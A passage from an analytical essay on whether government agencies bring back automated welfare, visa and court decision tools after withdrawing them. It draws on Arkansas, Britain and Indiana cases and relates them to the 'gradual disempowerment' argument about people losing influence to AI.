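That result assumes that AI tools make every part of rebuilding cheaper. In the last row of the table, programming accounts for 20 of the original 50, and the other 30 covers data agreements, procurement, testing and training. If AI tools cut the programming cost from 20 to 2, rebuilding still costs 32, and dismantling remains a strong deterrent.

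The expected legal and political penalty for restarting automation depends on the chance that someone stops the agency. Suppose losing a lawsuit carries a penalty of 60. If the chance of losing is 50 percent, the expected penalty is 30, which is low enough that an agency that kept its infrastructure restarts. A clear statute that raises the chance to 80 percent brings the expected penalty to 48, and the agency doesn't restart. But a ban deters much less when outsiders can't see what the software does. If there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone will notice the restart, the expected penalty falls to 24, and the agency restarts despite the statute.

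### Whether rebuilding is getting cheaper

Whole platforms are still expensive. Michigan's contract for MiUI had an estimated cost of $78 million, and the work took three and a half years. Indiana spent about $32.5 million on its eligibility system in the year to June 2025, according to the *June 2025 Quarterly Financial Review* (2025) from the state's Family and Social Services Administration. Neither figure shows what a rebuild would cost with current AI tools, since Michigan signed its contract in 2023 and Indiana's spending was on a system already in use.

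Tools that run on top of a platform can be much cheaper to obtain. In June 2026 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid was launching a 90-day pilot that would give Indiana free access to Oracle's AI software for finding Medicaid fraud, according to 96.3XKE's *Indiana FSSA to use artificial intelligence to find Medicaid fraud* (2026). A free trial is little evidence of what the software costs to make, and Oracle may hope for a paid contract afterwards. But a state that gets such an offer has almost no purchase cost to deter it.

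Ready-made tools were making automation easier to adopt before the recent advances in AI. Redden and colleagues recount that courts in Spokane, Washington, spent nearly three years testing a locally developed tool that assessed defendants before trial. Staff turnover, software faults and trouble connecting to state court data kept it from working as intended. Officials then replaced it with an off-the-shelf tool that needed less data.

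If selection tools are becoming cheap while platforms and data agreements stay expensive, deleting a model protects people less than it used to. Ending a data exchange should lose less of its protective effect, because an agency can buy a new model but still needs a legal right to see people's tax records.

### What followed the 61 cancelled or paused systems

Redden and colleagues compiled the largest available set of cases, a list of 61 systems. They asked researchers and civil society organisations for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. Their information runs to September 2020, and they say the list may be incomplete.

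Only some of the 61 cases help to test the latent-capacity argument, because a city that bans a tool it never bought has no infrastructure to keep. Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, although some of the police forces involved may have tried the technology informally.

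An agency's reason for stopping also affects how likely it is to automate again. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the decisions and legal action to 19, with some overlap. An agency that dropped a tool because it worked badly has a reason to try a better one, while one that lost in court may face the same legal objection again.

Redden and colleagues set out to explain why governments stopped, so their short summaries only sometimes mention what happened next. The examples point in different directions:

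- Houston's school district ended its contract for software that evaluated teachers in 2016 and did not replace it. Teachers who sued the district won on the ground that it had denied them due process.
- Los Angeles County dropped a pilot that scored children's risk of harm, partly because 95 percent of its alarms were false. The official report on the pilot still recommended that the county keep exploring predictive tools.
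- Pittsburgh's mayor stopped a programme that predicted crime "hot spots" and suggested that social workers might use such predictions instead of the police.
- Police in Santa Cruz, California, stopped using predictive policing in 2017, and the city council banned it three years later.

Santa Cruz is an exception to the premise that attention fades, because campaigners kept up the pressure and turned a police decision into a lasting rule. Houston fits the latent-capacity argument, since the district gave up the software and had not gone back to it by 2020, but the teachers' legal victory could explain that just as well.

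Four years or less is a short time to look for a return to automation, since the Dutch office took about five years to introduce IGB-huur. Three cases with longer records provide more evidence, though one of them, Arkansas, is not on the list of 61.

### Arkansas home care

Arkansas Medicaid pays for home care for frail older people and adults with physical disabilities. Before 2013, the state used a paper form to decide who was eligible, according to *Court Ordered Information*, a history published by the state's Department of Human Services. It then introduced an assessment tool called ArPath, at first only for eligibility. In January 2016 the department merged two care programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) with ArPath to set each person's hours of care. The federal government had approved the merger on the understanding that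 the state would use an objective tool to set those hours.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that about 100 people sought help from a legal charity within a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours of care and had lost 20 to 60 percent of it. People whose hours had increased had no reason to contact a lawyer, so these figures do not describe everyone in the programme. The director of the division in charge and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

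Seven people sued in January 2017. The court first protected only them, then in May 2018 barred the department from using RUGs for anyone. It ruled on procedural grounds, finding that the department's public notice had not properly explained the change. The ban would last only until the department adopted the rule correctly, so the department could end the ban itself by issuing a proper notice.

Arkansas had already chosen another system, the "independent assessment" system ARIA, in 2017 (Arkansas DHS, 2024). By December 2019, a nurse from the health company Optum was using ARIA to assess ARChoices applicants, and a state office made the final decision on the level of care they needed (AFMC, *ARChoices In Home Care*, 2019). It isn't clear how the programme now turns an assessment into hours of care.

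The state used standard formulas in a separate programme for personal care, such as help with physical needs. Arkansas Total Care's *Personal Care Services Authorization* (2025) describes a grid of times and hours that determined how much help each person could get. According to Acentra Health (2026), which handled the authorisation requests, Optum was assessing people in January 2026, placing them in a tier and applying the hours tool for adults. It is unclear whether software or a person assigned the tier. A grid is much easier to check than a 16-page algorithm that senior officials could not understand.

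Hill and Inman (2025) announced that Arkansas would also stop using ARIA to determine who needed personal care under its standard Medicaid plan, and would use a functional assessment and a treatment plan instead. Arkansas DHS's *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025) proposed making the change on 1 April 2026. This did not affect ARChoices, but it shows that a state can narrow the use of an assessment system without a court order.

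The old infrastructure explains little of what happened in Arkansas. The state brought in a new assessment system, ARIA, instead of repairing RUGs, and chose it before the court ruled against the algorithm statewide. The department said it adopted ARIA because federal rules required independent assessments for certain services and because people deserved a tested and objective method. Both reasons would still have applied if the state had dismantled ArPath and RUGs.

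### Britain's visa-sorting tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to give each visa applicant a red, yellow or green risk rating. Computer Weekly reported that the ministry had a list of nationalities it considered riskier but would not name them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sought judicial review, arguing that the tool was discriminatory and irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

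The charity's lawyers described a feedback loop, summarised in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Suppose applicants from two countries have equally good cases. Officials refuse 10 percent from the first country after a light check, but 20 percent from the second because the tool's output made them suspicious. The Home Office then cites the 20 percent refusal rate as grounds for keeping the second country on its list.

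The Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before the court could rule, "pending a redesign of the process". It promised to assess how any new system would affect equality and data protection, and to disclose the assessments.

Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reported that an interim system replaced the tool immediately. The Home Office stopped sorting some applications, including those from people eligible for an electronic visa waiver. It still sorted all the others by personal attributes such as previous travel, but not by nationality. This was an improvement, though previous travel may partly reflect nationality, since people from some countries find it much harder to get visas.

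The Home Office had therefore removed one criterion and kept the sorting. It is unclear whether software or staff did the interim sorting, or what the Home Office has used since the redesign it had promised by 30 October 2020. If software did the sorting, it never lost its selection authority, so that authority could not be restored.

Withdrawing the tool before a judgment may also have made it less risky for the Home Office to return to automation later. The charity got the tool stopped without a ruling that would bind the Home Office next time. In the restart model, the promised assessments raised the legal barrier to a new system, though probably by less than a court's finding of discrimination would have.

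### Indiana's welfare contract

Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM in 2006 to automate applications for food aid, Medicaid and other benefits. The state cancelled the contract in October 2009 after complaints of lost documents, long waits and wrongful refusals. By then, the rollout had reached 59 counties and about a third of the caseload. The state had paid IBM $355.9 million by June 2009.

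The cancellation removed IBM as lead contractor but kept much of what it had introduced. IBJ's *Indiana cancels $1.3B welfare contract* describes a planned "hybrid system" that would combine face-to-face service with IBM's call centres and document imaging. Affiliated Computer Services, which had worked under IBM, would work directly for the state. The state also planned to assign cases to county teams instead of letting any caseworker in the state open any file.

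Leaving was expensive. The state and IBM sued each other, and the dispute reached the Indiana Supreme Court, which ruled for the state. A government that expects years of litigation has a reason to put up with a bad system for longer, as a firm with a high exit cost does in Dixit's model.

Both halves of the hybrid were still in place sixteen years later. In the year to June 2025, the benefits division served 1.2 million walk-in visitors at 102 local offices, with at least one in every county, and handled 3 million calls. It had on average 1,270 state employees and 1,980 contract staff, so about 61 percent of its workforce came from outside companies. Indiana FSSA's *Professional Services Contract* shows that one company, Maximus, supported the central and regional centres that help with eligibility work. Indiana FSSA valued the contract at $369 million for April 2022 to December 2026.

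In January 2026, case managers in a different part of Medicaid began using an algorithm called interRAI to determine who qualified for certain care programmes, and by October the state was reviewing the assessments (Klemann, 2026, *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool*). The Oracle pilot for finding fraud came between January and October.

There is little evidence that this is IBM's project coming back. The federal government launched the Oracle pilot, and nothing suggests that interRAI depends on the call centres or document imaging the state kept in 2009. A gap of more than sixteen years also leaves room for many other causes. Still, experienced managers could well be a form of latent capacity, and Indiana FSSA's *About the Secretary* shows that Mitch Roob, who ran the agency from 2005 to 2009, returned to the post in January 2025.

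| Case | What stopped | What stayed | What came later | Did the old infrastructure help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | The RUGs algorithm, 2018 | The care programme and the requirement for an objective tool | A new assessment system, chosen in 2017 | Probably little |
| Britain | Nationality-based visa sorting, 2020 | Sorting by other attributes | An interim system at once, then unclear | Yes, if the same software did the new sorting |
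| Indiana | IBM's contract, 2009 | Call centres, document imaging and a subcontractor | Two new Medicaid tools in 2026 | No clear link |
| Spokane | A locally developed court tool | The court reforms it served | An off-the-shelf tool | Probably little |
| Houston | Teacher-scoring software, 2016 | Unclear | No replacement by 2020 | Not applicable |

Across these cases, whether the task continues seems to predict a return to automation better than whether the old software remains. Arkansas still had to assess people's need for care and Spokane's courts still had to decide whom to release before trial, so both replaced their tools. The Netherlands is better evidence that keeping the infrastructure makes renewed automation more likely, because staff there reused particular data and processes.

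### Objections to the argument

A benefit agency can't remove everything after a scandal, because it needs its platform to pay people. But it can remove the parts that payment doesn't depend on. Anna's agency could delete the rule that turns a flag into a debt, her old flag, and any model that ranks flagged claims, and still pay her on time. It therefore doesn't have to keep the latent capacity for automation in those parts.

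Renewed automation may also be an improvement. Applicants learn from IGB-huur why an official is checking them, which they could not learn from the old Dutch model, and Australia's payroll data prevent the errors that averaging caused. In the restart model, a rebuilding cost of 50 after dismantling would stop a careful agency as surely as a reckless one. A law can be more selective, for example by forbidding debts based on an annual average but permitting the use of actual fortnightly pay. This is a strong reason to prefer legal limits to dismantling where the law is clear and someone can enforce it.

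The sample is also biased, which could create a false link between keeping the infrastructure and automating again. Suppose 100 agencies keep their infrastructure after a reversal and 100 dismantle it, and 30 in each group later automate again. Journalists spot 20 of the 30 restarts on old platforms, because they recognize the names, but only 10 of the 30 on new ones. They also cover 14 of the 70 agencies in each group that never restart. In the published cases, the restart rate would be 59 percent (20 out of 34) among agencies that kept their infrastructure and 42 percent (10 out of 24) among those that dismantled it, although the true rate in both groups is 30 percent.

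The kind of work an agency does may also be a confounder. Benefit agencies need platforms and face constant pressure to process claims cheaply, so they would keep more infrastructure and automate more even if neither caused the other. A police force that gives up facial recognition has less need to keep the infrastructure.

A better study would list every withdrawal in a country as it happened, record which parts the agency kept, and follow each case for ten years. The 31 systems that governments stopped after using them would be a good place to start, since the earliest reversals are already old enough for a ten-year follow-up. The study would also need a way to find unreported restarts. The public registers of automated systems that Redden and colleagues recommend would help, provided agencies recorded withdrawals and restarts as well as new systems.

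### What the cases can say about gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as they hand more and more functions to AI, and that this loss could become "effectively irreversible" even if no AI system seizes power.

Their argument starts from two ways people keep such systems working in their interest. People act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because economies and governments need their labour and thinking. If AI replaces that work, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first weakens too. Competition then pushes organisations to give up human oversight because it slows them down, and people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when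 companies use profits from AI to influence the laws that govern it.

The benefit cases show that people can still take decisions back from software, though often after serious harm. MiDAS decided fraud cases for less than two years, and a lawsuit by seven people ended Arkansas's use of RUGs.

The idea that institutions depend on having people inside them also has some support. Michigan's director turned off automatic fraud findings after warnings from her own employees, which she would not have had if nobody at the agency had still understood the cases. The Dutch office can't go back to calculating allowances by hand, but officials and parliament still control the result because they decide the rules that TVS applies.

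None of this tests the claim of irreversibility. No competitor will put a benefit agency out of business for employing too many officials, although budget pressure can have a similar effect. The software in most of these cases was also far simpler than the AI Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. Most importantly, each reversal depended on people and institutions outside the agency, such as judges, reporters and legislators, who had kept their own power. The irreversibility claim concerns a world in which people have lost influence in many such institutions at once. The successful lawsuit in Arkansas and the new algorithm in Indiana don't show whether courts could still help in that world.

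*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments interrupted the *use* of particular systems in all of these cases, but technology could still advance and officials could still make fewer decisions overall. An agency that withdraws one tool and later adopts two ends up more automated, even though the withdrawal was a real reversal. To tell whether an agency is becoming more or less automated, researchers would need to measure the share of its decisions that people make each year and assess whether its staff could take over the rest if a court ordered them to.
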